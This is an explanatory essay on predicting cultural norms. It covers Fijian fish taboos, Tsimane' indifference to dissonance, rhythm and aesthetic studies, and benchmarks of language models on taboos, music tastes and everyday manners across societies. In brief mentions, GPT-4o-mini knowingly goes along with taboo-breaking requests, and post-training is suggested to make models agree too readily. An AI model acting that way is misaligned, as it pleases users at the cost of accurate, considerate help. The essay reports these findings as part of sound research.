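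Henrich and Henrich studied this in three villages on Yasawa Island, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Large predatory fish there can carry ciguatera, a poison that microscopic algae produce and that builds up along the food chain. It causes diarrhoea and odd sensations such as tingling, sometimes for months, and it can harm a foetus or reach a baby through breast milk. Of 60 adults the team interviewed, 58 percent had suffered fish poisoning.

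The team then asked mothers in the villages about a list of 17 foods. Seventy answered about pregnancy and 61 about breastfeeding. The list included moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle because they can be toxic. More than 87 percent of the women said that each of these five was taboo in pregnancy. Far fewer named any other food, and fewer than 5 percent named fruit, yams or cassava.

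To see whether the taboos worked, the researchers asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and any fish poisonings. When the women were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, they had a 7.0 percent chance of fish poisoning per year. The rate was 4.3 percent during pregnancy as a whole. In the last 28 weeks, after the period when many women can't stand any fish, it was 4.8 percent, about 30 percent below the usual rate. During breastfeeding it was 2.7 percent, about 60 percent below the usual rate.

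These rates are uncertain. They rely on women's memories and, judging by the average time the women had spent pregnant, on only about nine poisonings during pregnancy. Nearly everyone observed the taboos, so there was no comparison group of women who ignored them. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something else about pregnancy and breastfeeding could have lowered the rates. Oddly, poisoning was rarest during breastfeeding, when only a slim majority avoided shark and most women ate turtle again. The researchers suggest that women's resistance to toxins recovers after birth, which is possible, but then the taboos would explain less of the low rate.

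The match between the taboos and the toxic species is much stronger evidence, and so is the way women learned the taboos. Most had learned from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, almost a third mentioned elders, and nearly a quarter mentioned "wise women" known for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5 percent mentioned direct experience. Researchers still dispute how blindly people copy such customs. Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* discusses the most popular example, the laborious processing that removes poison from cassava, and raises the possibility that cooks were partly going by taste.

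### The eel that isn't poisonous

A minority of the Fijian women also avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless. Henrich and Henrich think these women were extending the rule about moray eels, which villagers consider similar. They predicted that women who had learned the local rules less well would be more likely to do this. Women who avoided freshwater eels did agree with the consensus on fewer of the other foods, 87 percent compared with 93 percent for the other women.

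Octopus provides a small test of Douglas's theory because the team measured how people classify it separately from whether they avoid it. When the team asked 140 adults what kind of thing an octopus or squid is, 44 percent called it a fish, 39 percent put it with other animals and 15 percent didn't know. A minority of women avoided octopus in pregnancy, which fits the idea that animals that are hard to classify are easy to forbid. But over 90 percent of villagers classed sharks, rock cod and moray eels as fish, so being hard to classify can't explain the strongest taboos.

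About a fifth of the women avoided meat from land animals. All of them named pork, and only one also mentioned beef. Pigs and cows are both mammals that the villagers eat, and the theory about germs in meat does not obviously explain why women would avoid pork more than beef. The researchers mention that pigs eat garbage and that people may find them rather human, but these explanations are guesses.

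*Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* reports that breastfeeding women in Komodo District, Indonesia, are not allowed to eat parrotfish, rabbitfish, sea urchins or shellfish, which people say upset the baby's stomach. Hardly any of the Fijian women avoided shellfish. A predictor could use general knowledge to infer that both societies restrict the seafood that nursing mothers eat, but naming the species would require information about local toxins and any local history behind the taboos.

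The kind of thing a society forbids is partly predictable, while the particular item often depends on local history. Sometimes the item is predictable too, when there is a strong practical reason for the taboo, as with the Fijian taboo on moray eel. But a predictor that always assumed such a reason would do badly, because the pregnancy taboos on milk and eggs deprive women of food they need.

### Do language models know what is taboo?

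CulShield (He et al.) is a benchmark of 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. In China, for example, giving a man a green hat is taboo because it implies that his wife is unfaithful. The benchmark includes a question about whether one can give a green hat to a Chinese man. It also includes questions with a detail changed to reverse the answer, such as whether one can give the hat to a Saudi.

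The altered questions can show whether a model distinguishes between countries. If the two sets of questions differed only in the country, a model that ignored the country would give the same answer to both versions, so its accuracy on the two sets would add up to about 100 percent. In English, PolyLM-13B, an older open model, scored 45 and 58 percent, a total of only 103. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 80 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71 and 89 percent. These two models could clearly match some taboos to their countries, though both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

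Models often failed to use this knowledge in conversation. CulShield also includes 4,415 requests that look innocent but invite the model to break a taboo. For example, a user might ask for a cheerful note to go with a green hat for a Chinese colleague. For 68 percent of the taboos, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo when asked directly in English but still went along with the request. Testing only with such requests would therefore underestimate what a model knows.

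He and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract these taboos from websites, and kept a taboo only if an authoritative source stated it or at least two statements agreed. This is a sensible way to avoid errors, but it favours taboos that people have written about repeatedly. CulShield therefore tests whether models remember and apply taboos already described in text, not whether they can infer taboos. Accuracy was higher for English-speaking countries and for Catholic and Protestant Europe than for Orthodox Europe and for West and South Asia, as one might expect if models do better on cultures with more training text.

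### Divorce and other contested conduct

*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) compared language models' moral judgments with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people whether acts such as divorce, abortion, stealing property and cheating on taxes can be justified. The paper used answers on 19 topics from 55 countries, averaged on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). It scored the models' judgments based, for instance, on whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence approving of divorce in a country or to one condemning it. The English-language models of the time captured differences between countries rather poorly. Fine-tuning on survey answers helped, but it made the models worse at predicting English speakers' norms.

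*Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) and *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (2024) used the same survey and also got weak results. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found much higher correlations for newer models such as GPT-4o than for older and smaller ones. However, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models tended to understate the differences between countries.

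A high correlation across all topics and countries may reflect only views that people hold nearly everywhere, such as that stealing is wrong. Correlating the predictions for divorce alone across the 55 countries would be more informative.

Contamination is a problem here too, because the survey has run since 1981 and researchers and journalists have written about its results for decades. Even without the survey, a model could learn a lot about attitudes to divorce from a country's divorce rate, its family law and the teachings of its main religion. Few such clues exist for a taboo on rabbitfish. The topic also seems to matter in other ways, since Eriksson and colleagues found that models predict norms better for behaviour that people see as vulgar.

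### Using unpublished field notes

None of these studies withheld a taboo from a model and asked the model to infer it. Anthropologists often have unpublished field notes that could be used for such a test. A researcher could remove the food rules from the notes about a village and give a model the rest, including what people catch and farm, which illnesses they fear, how they sort animals and whom they dislike. The model would then predict what share of people avoid each item on a checklist like the Fijian one.

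The model should have to beat two simple rules, one that predicts taboos on anything poisonous and one that copies the taboos of the nearest village where they are known. It would also be worth removing the village's name from the test, in case earlier visitors had written about the village. On Yasawa Island, the poison rule alone would have identified all five main taboos. It would have been harder to predict that some women avoid a harmless eel, and that those who give up meat avoid pork but still eat beef.

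## Aesthetic conventions and tastes in art and music

Tastes in music and art don't protect people from food poisoning, so they can't have spread for the reason the Fijian fish taboos may have, but they aren't necessarily arbitrary. Human ears and eyes work much the same way everywhere, which may make some sounds and shapes unpleasant to almost everyone. People also learn to like the music they grow up with, and they may choose music partly because of who else listens to it.

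### Chords in the Amazon

Most Western listeners find that the A above middle C on a piano sounds pleasant with the E above it and harsh with the next key, A sharp. Musicians call the pleasant combination consonant and the harsh one dissonant. The A vibrates 440 times a second, the E about 660 and the A sharp about 466.

In the nineteenth century, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz explained the harshness as roughness. When two notes are close in frequency, their combined sound swells and fades at a rate equal to the difference. For A and A sharp that is 26 times a second, and people hear swelling at roughly 15 to 100 times a second as a buzz. Another explanation is that people like harmonicity, which is how closely the frequencies in a sound match those of a single note. A sung note contains vibrations at whole-number multiples of its basic frequency. The A at 440 and the E at 660 are both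 multiples of 220, so together they resemble a single voice, while the A and the A sharp don't fit any single note well. A third possibility is that people like the combinations they hear most often.

In *Musical consonance*, a review of the evidence, McBride (2025) gives one reason these explanations are hard to tell apart. Musicians tend to use the intervals (distances in pitch) that people like, and people come to like the intervals they hear, so the intervals people like are also the common ones, whether the liking or the use came first. Comparing countries doesn't help much if everyone has heard the same pop songs.

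The Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, had heard very few musical harmonies. By all accounts, they do not sing or play in harmony, or even perform in groups. *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (McDermott, Schultz and colleagues, 2016) tested 64 people in a Tsimane' village that had no electricity and was reachable only by canoe. It compared them with 24 people in the Bolivian capital, 26 in a small town and 48 Americans, about half of whom were musicians. Everyone listened over headphones and rated how pleasant each sound was on a four-point scale.

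The Americans, especially the musicians, strongly preferred consonant chords. The Bolivians in the city and the town preferred them less strongly. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant.

They rated recordings of laughter above recordings of gasps, as every other group did, which shows that they had understood the task. They also disliked roughness. The team tested this by playing two tones close in pitch, either both to the same ear, which makes them buzz, or one to each ear, which largely prevents the buzzing. All the groups preferred the smoother version.

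In a second study, with 50 other Tsimane' and 47 American musicians, the team layered recordings of Tsimane' songs to make harmonies. The Americans preferred the consonant versions, although the music was foreign to them, and the Tsimane' had no clear preference. The Tsimane' could hear the relevant difference. They noticed much more often than chance when the team mistuned half the components of a tone, and even the listeners who were best at this were indifferent to dissonance. They did prefer notes that were further apart. Their ratings of synthetic two-note chords correlated at 0.94 with the size of the interval, while the Americans' ratings showed no such pattern.

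This is good evidence that people can lack a preference for consonance even when they hear it and dislike roughness. But the Tsimane' are only one society, and their music has no harmony. The study doesn't show what people would like if they grew up with music full of intervals that Western listeners find harsh. McBride also thinks a weak inborn bias is still possible, because some intervals are more common in the world's music than chance would explain.

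Someone who knew only how ears work could predict that people dislike roughness, but might well assume that everyone likes consonance. A reader with a description of Tsimane' music could infer that people who grow up without harmony may not care about consonance, if people come to like the harmonies they grow up with. A current language model wouldn't need to make this inference, because *Nature* published the result in 2016.

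### Tapping out a rhythm

In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) studied rhythm by testing 923 people in 39 groups from 15 countries, including Malian dancers, Turkish folk musicians and students in Boston.

The method resembles the game of telephone. A participant hears a repeating pattern of three clicks, separated by random gaps that add up to two seconds, and taps along. The computer then plays those taps back as the next pattern, and the process continues for five rounds. People's taps drift towards rhythms that come naturally to them. For instance, someone who starts with gaps of 700, 790 and 510 milliseconds might end up near 750, 750 and 500, a ratio of 3:3:2.

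In all 39 groups, the taps clustered around ratios of small whole numbers. Every group had the simplest two, 1:1:1 and 1:1:2, but the importance of the others varied. The 3:3:2 rhythm was strongest among dancers from a village in Mali, and 46 percent of the recorded excerpts from their repertoire featured it prominently. It did not appear as a distinct rhythm among the Tsimane' or among Chinese non-musicians. The 2:2:3 rhythm was strong among traditional musicians in Bulgaria, Turkey and Botswana, who play music that uses it. Groups in Mali were also drawn to a more complex ratio, 7:2:3, which Malian drummers recognised as the rhythm of a popular dance called Maraka.

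Tapping shows how people hear and reproduce rhythms, not which ones they enjoy. Still, the findings suggest how a predictor could combine general and local knowledge. The preference for whole-number ratios leaves only a few likely rhythms, and recordings or descriptions of local dances help to choose among them.

Knowing a person's country may not be enough to predict their musical preferences. Malian students and Malian musicians speak nearly the same languages, but their rhythms clearly differed. Students and online participants around the world resembled Americans more closely than other groups did, presumably because they listen to similar music. If researchers test a model only against people they can recruit online, they will therefore underestimate how much societies differ, and a model that ignores culture will seem more accurate than it is.

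### Shapes, colours and melodies

*Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (Lee, Van Geert et al., 2025) compared several kinds of taste, using 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people recruited online in 10 countries. Participants rated rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours, or pairs of notes played either together (harmony) or one after the other (melody). A program generated each item at random from a continuous range, so the researchers didn't have to choose examples that might reflect Western ideas about art.

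They then measured how closely countries agreed, using two correlations. One compared how much people liked particular items, such as a certain blue next to a certain green. The other compared how much they liked the relation between an item's two parts, such as the interval between two notes, whatever their pitch.

| | Agreement on particular items | Agreement on relations |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.84 | 0.89 |
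| Curved lines | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Colour pairs | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Harmony | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Melody | 0.25 | 0.38 |

People in every country studied liked squares, and no country particularly liked the golden ratio, the proportion of about 1.6 to 1 that some writers on art consider ideal. Countries agreed that bluish colours were attractive but not on how different two paired colours should be. In harmony, by contrast, they agreed on the intervals between notes but not on pitch.

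People within each country also agreed less about melody, and two noisy averages can't correlate highly even if the underlying tastes are the same, so the low figures for melody don't necessarily mean that melodic taste is mostly cultural. The high agreement on intervals doesn't contradict the Tsimane' result, because people who answer online surveys have usually heard plenty of Western harmony. But the preferences of Indian and Nigerian participants varied less from one interval to another, and Mexicans did not particularly dislike the tritone, an interval that many Western listeners find harsh.

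Some of the differences would have been hard to guess. Only the Japanese favoured straight lines, which were least popular in France. South Koreans especially liked rectangles with proportions of 4:3 and 3:2, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because these proportions are familiar from screens and pictures. But people in the other nine countries look at screens too, so this explanation would not have helped predict the result. Predicting a country's tastes from its neighbour's would have worked for Japan and South Korea, whose tastes were consistently similar, but the European countries formed no clear group.

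### Hit songs and the ceiling on prediction

A society's tastes may also depend on accidents, which researchers normally can't study because each society has only one history. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by letting tastes develop separately in several small artificial societies.

The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download songs from a list of 48 by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others could also see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs arranged at random and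 then with the songs in each world listed in order of popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. The hits also varied from world to world, and varied more when the songs were listed in order of popularity. The researchers treated a song's popularity among the independent participants as a measure of its quality. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

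The disagreement between worlds limits how well anyone can predict the charts. Suppose a song's success has a part that is the same in every world and an accidental part that is separate in each:

success in one world = common part + accident

Before a world starts, a predictor can at best know the part of a song's success that is common to all worlds. If the accidents are independent and equally large in each world, and songs' success in two worlds correlates at *r*, then no prediction can correlate with the outcome in one world at more than the square root of *r*. For example, if *r* is 0.49, even a predictor who knew the common part exactly could reach only 0.7.

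Salganik and colleagues say such limits apply no matter how much skill or information a predictor has. That is true of information about the songs and the listeners, but someone who had seen a world's first few hundred downloads could predict better. A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the influence of the counts by inverting the songs' popularity and showing the false figures to later participants, 12,207 people in all. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although this did not hold for the market as a whole.

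A language model trained on a society's newspapers has some information about its history, so the limit on its accuracy may be much higher than the limit for the aliens on the savannah. But if the newspapers printed the early charts, the training data already includes part of the answer when the model predicts the later ones. Nobody can measure the limit for a real society, because there are no parallel worlds to compare it with.

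Downloads are also an imperfect measure of taste, because the counts may have affected which songs participants tried more than which ones they liked after hearing them. But participants saw only a number next to each song. Radio, advertising and friends probably influence people more strongly, so chance may well have a larger effect on which songs succeed in real music markets.

### Simulating American listeners

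The teenagers saw only strangers' choices, but people usually know what sort of person listens to opera. In *Distinction*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described how closely taste follows social class. In 1996, the American sociologists Richard Peterson and Roger Kern described how high-status Americans were changing from snobs into "omnivores", who liked many kinds of music.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, tested whether language models could reproduce such patterns. They used the 2012 edition of the Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, which asked Americans whether they liked to listen to each of 17 kinds of music. For each of 9,249 respondents, the researchers told a model the person's age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, income and whether they lived in a city. They also told it the year was 2012, and had it answer the same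 questions as that person. GPT-4.1 answered 30 times for each respondent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered 15 times each, for a total of 554,940 simulated respondents. All three models date from early 2025.

The simulated people liked far too many genres. Real respondents liked 24 percent of the 17 genres on average, or about four, while Claude's simulated people liked 40 percent and those of the other two models liked 46 percent. Only 19 percent of real respondents liked folk music, compared with 82 percent of GPT-4.1's simulated people. The errors varied by genre, though, and GPT-4.1 was within a percentage point on hip-hop.

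To compare individuals, Ma and colleagues used the Jaccard distance, which takes all the genres that at least one of two people likes and measures the fraction that only one of them likes. If a real woman likes jazz, blues and country and her simulated counterpart likes jazz, blues, folk and gospel, they differ on three of the five genres, so the distance is 0.6. Distances were slightly larger for white, richer and more educated respondents, the opposite of what we would expect if simulations were worse for groups that have written less of the internet. The pattern for race reversed when the researchers counted only popular genres. But all the personal characteristics together explained just 6 percent of the variation in distance, so a shortage of text by minorities doesn't seem to be the main problem.

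The models also misjudged which tastes go together. Ma and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which is 0 if liking one genre is unrelated to liking another, and 1 if either can be predicted perfectly from the other. Across all 136 pairs of genres, the values for simulated people were almost unrelated to those for real people, with a correlation of 0.06, even though the averages were close, at 0.25 and 0.26. The link between blues and classic rock was 0.40 among real people and 0.04 among simulated ones, while the link between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 among real people and 0.61 among simulated ones.

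Nearly all the simulated people liked classic rock, so its link with blues couldn't be above about 0.3. Part of this error therefore comes from the models overstating how many people like classic rock. Cramér's V also doesn't show the direction of a link. The high value for hip-hop and bluegrass probably means that simulated people who liked one tended to reject the other, since the models gave a taste for hip-hop mostly to Black and other non-white characters and a taste for bluegrass to white ones.

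The table compares some of these group differences in the survey and in the simulations, in percentage points, after adjusting for respondents' other characteristics.

| Difference in the share who like a genre | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Broadway: women minus men | +11 | +56 |
| Country: women minus men | +5 | +1 |
| Bluegrass: white minus non-white | +12 | +50 |
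| Hip-hop: white minus non-white | −11 | −43 |
| Pop: white minus non-white | +8 | −17 |

Most of these errors exaggerated a real difference, but the error for pop reversed one, and the models showed almost none of the real tendency for more women than men to like country. The models also mostly made a genre's fans seem younger than they were. Among the simulated people, the link between being young and liking alternative rock was about twenty times as strong as in the survey. The relationship between social class and taste in the simulated responses was decades out of date. Richer simulated people liked classical music, jazz and opera more, much as Bourdieu might have expected, but income had no clear connection with liking any of the three among the real respondents.

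Ma and colleagues offer two possible reasons, but their study could not test them. Post-training rewards agreeable answers, which may make a model answer yes too often. The training text may also be misleading, because people often write that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young, but rarely list everything they listen to. Comparing a model before and after post-training would help separate the two.

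Lack of exposure to the survey is a weak explanation for the models' errors. Researchers have written about its results for decades, and few countries have produced as much text about their music as the United States. The models might have done better if they had been asked directly what percentage of Americans like folk music.

### Predicting taste abroad

If models misjudge who likes country music in the United States, they may do worse with listeners elsewhere, but there is very little direct evidence of this. Lee and colleagues' study involved no language models, but its ratings would suit a test of cross-cultural accuracy. Most research on models and taste covers one population or mixes several together. *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025), for instance, instructed a model to rate recipes by "standard American omnivore taste preferences".

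Programs that judge images have a similar problem. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how attractive a picture is. Most of the people whose ratings trained it were English-speaking photographers or Western AI enthusiasts. Some of the ratings came from photography contests, where people voted on how good a picture was for a set topic, such as skyscapes. Almost all the participants in *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a newer collection of ratings of art, fashion and landscapes, are from East Asia. A program trained on either collection could be accurate for people like its raters but inaccurate for others.

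*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) compared how people in Italy, Argentina and Japan responded to the same clips, which were meant to evoke tastes such as sweetness. The Italians and Argentines preferred clips from a fine-tuned version of the music generator, but the Japanese did not. The generator was making music, not predicting ratings, so this is only indirect evidence that what a model learns about taste in one society may not apply in another.

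The clearest success is in predicting individuals' tastes. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) describes a system that interviewed people about their taste in pictures and then predicted their ratings. It was more accurate than human predictors, whose guesses leaned towards their own ratings, and its errors were smaller than the changes in people's own ratings over time. However, people had described their taste to the system, so this result does not show that it can predict preferences it was never told about.

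People who try to predict taste in a foreign country may well make the same mistake. A model has no upbringing to mislead it in this way, but it may have a bias of its own. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT and Mixtral, an open model, to list the top 100 musicians in various categories and to rate different countries' musical cultures. Both models strongly favoured the West. Kruspe asked for the models' own judgments, so they might still have been able to predict that listeners in Lagos or Jakarta would choose differently.

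## Predicting everyday norms in 90 societies

Researchers have tested language models on manners in far more countries than they have on music. Manners include whether it is all right to sing on a bus or cry in a library. People seldom write down rules for such things, but most people who grew up in a place could say right away what is acceptable there.

### American manners

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) first tested GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, on norms in the United States. The test used 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours, such as belching or praying aloud, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or an elevator. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5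 five times to estimate the average American rating of each scenario, then averaged its answers.

GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 percent of the variance in the real averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants were further from the average than that. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all later models, each came closer than at least 98 percent of the participants.

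But the participants gave their own view, not an estimate of the average. A woman who has no objection to belching in bars might rate it 8 when the average is 4. She would count as four points off even if she knew that most Americans object to it. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be. That is probably true to some extent, but the comparison still favours the model.

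A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed the difference in tasks by asking 320 people to estimate the American averages themselves. The six models tested still clearly beat the average person, so that difference doesn't explain the earlier result. Many people gave extreme answers even when asked to guess an average. Pooling people's estimates helped a great deal because their mistakes differed, while pooling the models' estimates helped very little because their mistakes were similar. The best estimates came from combining people and models.

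Some of GPT-4.5's mistakes are odd. It rated reading in church 2.7, while Americans rated it 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of hymnals and prayer books. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while Americans rated it 7.7. The human ratings come from a 2023 study, so they may have been in GPT-4.5's training text, but a model that had memorised them would not have made these errors.

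All of this is within-society accuracy for one society, and probably the one with the most written about it.

### Fifteen behaviours in ten situations

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) describes the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which provides the data for a wider test. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Each scenario paired one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations. Norms varied much more between situations than between societies. People nearly everywhere think that kissing at a job interview is inappropriate and that talking in a park is fine.

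The samples are a weakness. Researchers recruited people through email, social media and survey companies, and the typical participant was a student in their twenties. Only 15,599 people passed the attention check. The averages for each scenario in each society are usually based on about 54 ratings, but a few are based on a single person's rating.

However, the same participants answered questions about their values, and the differences between societies resembled those in nationally representative surveys. The correlation was 0.85 for belief in God and 0.73 for attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality. This suggests that the samples reflect differences in values reasonably well, but nobody has representative data for checking their answers about everyday behaviour such as singing on buses.

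Eriksson and colleagues asked four models five times to estimate the average rating of each scenario in each society. The table shows how well the models did.

| Model | Within-society correlation | Cross-cultural correlation | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

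The first column measures accuracy across the 150 scenarios in one society, and the second measures it across societies for one scenario. Compression is the spread of a model's estimates between societies, divided by the real spread. All three figures are averages.

The models were good at predicting which behaviours a society accepts but poor at predicting which societies accept a given behaviour. A model could score high in the first column by predicting the same shared pattern for every society. Survey noise isn't the main reason for the low scores in the second column. Because each survey average comes from a limited number of people, even a perfect predictor would score only about 0.90. Correcting for this and for randomness in the models' answers raises the range only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

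A mismatch between students and the general public doesn't explain much either. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its answers correlated with the students' own ratings at 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general question.

The models compared less favorably with individual people here than in the American study. In the average society, GPT-5's estimates were closer to the society's average ratings than 55 percent of respondents' own ratings were, though this share was 5 percent in one society and 94 percent in another. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on this measure, at 82 percent, although it had the lowest cross-cultural correlation of the four models. All four underestimated how tolerant people are, but Claude had the smallest overall bias, at 0.2 points on average, compared with 0.6 for GPT-5.4.

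### What a correlation of 0.27 means

Eriksson and colleagues don't convert their correlations into odds, but a short calculation of that kind makes them easier to interpret. Pick a scenario and two societies at random. How often would GPT-5 correctly say which society is more tolerant? If the real ratings and the estimates follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), the answer depends only on the correlation *r*:

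chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

This comes from treating the real ratings and the estimates as two arrows from the same point, with an angle between them whose cosine is *r*. A random pair of societies corresponds to a random line through that point, and the estimates put the pair in the wrong order when the line separates the arrows. When *r* is 0.27, the angle is about 74 degrees, so a random line separates the arrows 74 times in 180, or 41 percent of the time.

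GPT-5 would therefore order 59 percent of pairs of societies correctly, compared with 57 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 61 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50 percent by chance. For pairs of behaviours in the same society, GPT-5's correlation of 0.86 implies that it would order 83 percent correctly. So it would usually predict correctly whether Peruvians object more to singing or to eating on a bus, but it would be only slightly better than chance at predicting whether Peruvians or Poles object more to singing there.

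These percentages are rough. The real ratings don't follow a perfect bell curve, and averaging the correlations hides large differences between scenarios.

### Should a predictor make societies look alike?

A compression ratio of about a half means that the real differences between societies were around twice as large as the models' estimates. Anyone who used the estimates to find out how much societies differ would be badly misled, but predicting small differences can still be sensible when information is limited. Someone who has to guess the heights of strangers without seeing them should guess the average every time, even though their heights differ.

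With a little information, the guesses should vary a little. The right amount follows from the mathematics. To make the average squared error as small as possible, a predictor should guess the expected value given everything it knows. For guesses of this kind, the covariance between guess and truth equals the variance of the guesses, so the correlation simplifies:

*r* = covariance ÷ (spread of guesses × spread of truth) = spread of guesses ÷ spread of truth

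The last expression is the compression ratio. An optimally cautious predictor with a correlation of 0.27 would therefore have a compression ratio of 0.27, so compression alone doesn't prove that a predictor has made an error.

GPT-5's ratio was 0.49, well above its correlation of 0.27, and the other three models' ratios were also above their correlations. By this standard, all four models predicted differences that were too large given their accuracy, even though these were smaller than the real differences. To get the best guess from GPT-5, a user would have had to shrink its predicted differences further, to about 55 percent of their size (0.27 ÷ 0.49).

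The same reasoning shows how much the models' information about particular societies was worth. Suppose someone replaced a model's 90 estimates for a scenario with their average, so that every society got the same rating. Relative to the error from doing this, the squared error from using the separate estimates is

1 + *c*² − 2*rc*

where *c* is the compression ratio, leaving out any bias that affects all societies equally. For GPT-5 this comes to 0.98, so the separate estimates reduce the error by only about 2 percent. Gemini's reduce it by 9 percent, and Claude's make it very slightly larger. This treats every scenario as if it had the average correlation and compression, so it describes a typical scenario at best, but for such a scenario it hardly mattered whether the user told Claude Opus 4.6 which country the question was about.

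Within each society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so a general reluctance to give extreme numbers doesn't explain the small differences between societies in the models' ratings.

### Kissing and newspapers

The correlations behind the averages varied widely by behaviour. For kissing, GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation was 0.62, which would put about 71 percent of pairs of societies in the right order. For flirting it was 0.58 and for cursing 0.42, but for reading a newspaper it was 0.11 and for talking 0.07, which is hardly better than guessing. The behaviours that were easy to predict were largely the same for all four models.

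The survey also asked people what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would consider the main problem with it, with options including that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Eriksson and colleagues found that models did better on the scenarios that more people called vulgar, even after allowing for how much societies differed on each scenario. They first noticed this in GPT-5, then registered it publicly as a prediction before testing the other three models, and it held for all three. Still, there were only 15 behaviours, and few of them strike people as particularly vulgar.

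The researchers suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Travel guides warn tourists about kissing in public but rarely mention reading newspapers. If this is the reason, the models did well on kissing because their training text more or less stated the norms. Alternatively, attitudes to kissing may closely follow how religious or conservative a society is, while attitudes to reading a newspaper in a restaurant don't follow anything so general. A model could then infer attitudes to kissing without having read about them. The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows which norms were in the training text.

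Models also made smaller errors in richer countries. GPT-5's average within-society correlation was 0.89 in the West and 0.78 in Africa. But norms in richer countries tended to be closer to the global average, and people there used more of the rating scale. Adjusting for these differences removed most of the advantage, and sometimes all of it, so models knowing more about places with more text may explain little of it.

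By a different measure, GPT-5 did no better on Western societies than on African or Asian ones. When people in a Western society rated a scenario one point more acceptable than the global average, GPT-5's estimate rose by 0.25 points on average. The increase was also 0.25 points in Africa, and it was 0.38 in Asia. So GPT-5 may have predicted Western ratings well mainly because they were easy to predict, not because it knew what was distinctive about Western societies.

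### Asking in Arabic

The models answered in English about people who had taken the survey in their own languages. A model that learned about Turkish manners mainly from Turkish text might predict them better when asked in Turkish. To test this, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies using the survey's own translations. The cross-cultural correlations rose by between 0.04 and 0.12. The predicted differences between societies also grew, and Claude Opus 4.6's compression ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82.

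The growth in Claude's ratio may not reflect knowledge, though. If a model tends to give higher numbers in German than in Chinese, asking about each country in its own language will make the countries look more different. The researchers checked this by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using each country's own language brought the predicted differences closer to the real ones for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but not for GPT-5 or Claude. With only four countries, the improvements could be due to chance.

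Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The countries also share a language and religion, so a model can't rely on either to predict how their norms differ. On the researchers' measure, a model would score 1 if it fully captured the difference between the two countries and 0 if it captured none of it. The four models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. Their predictions may have reflected something about Arab countries in general, but they didn't distinguish these two. This is only one pair, and the kissing questions, on which models do best, were missing for Saudi Arabia.

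The name of the country seems to matter more than the language in other settings too. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that all three models moved towards more collectivist values when a user stated a country outside the United States, and that the stated country was the dominant influence on each model. Claude moved a little further when the user also wrote in the local language.

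### When nobody names a country

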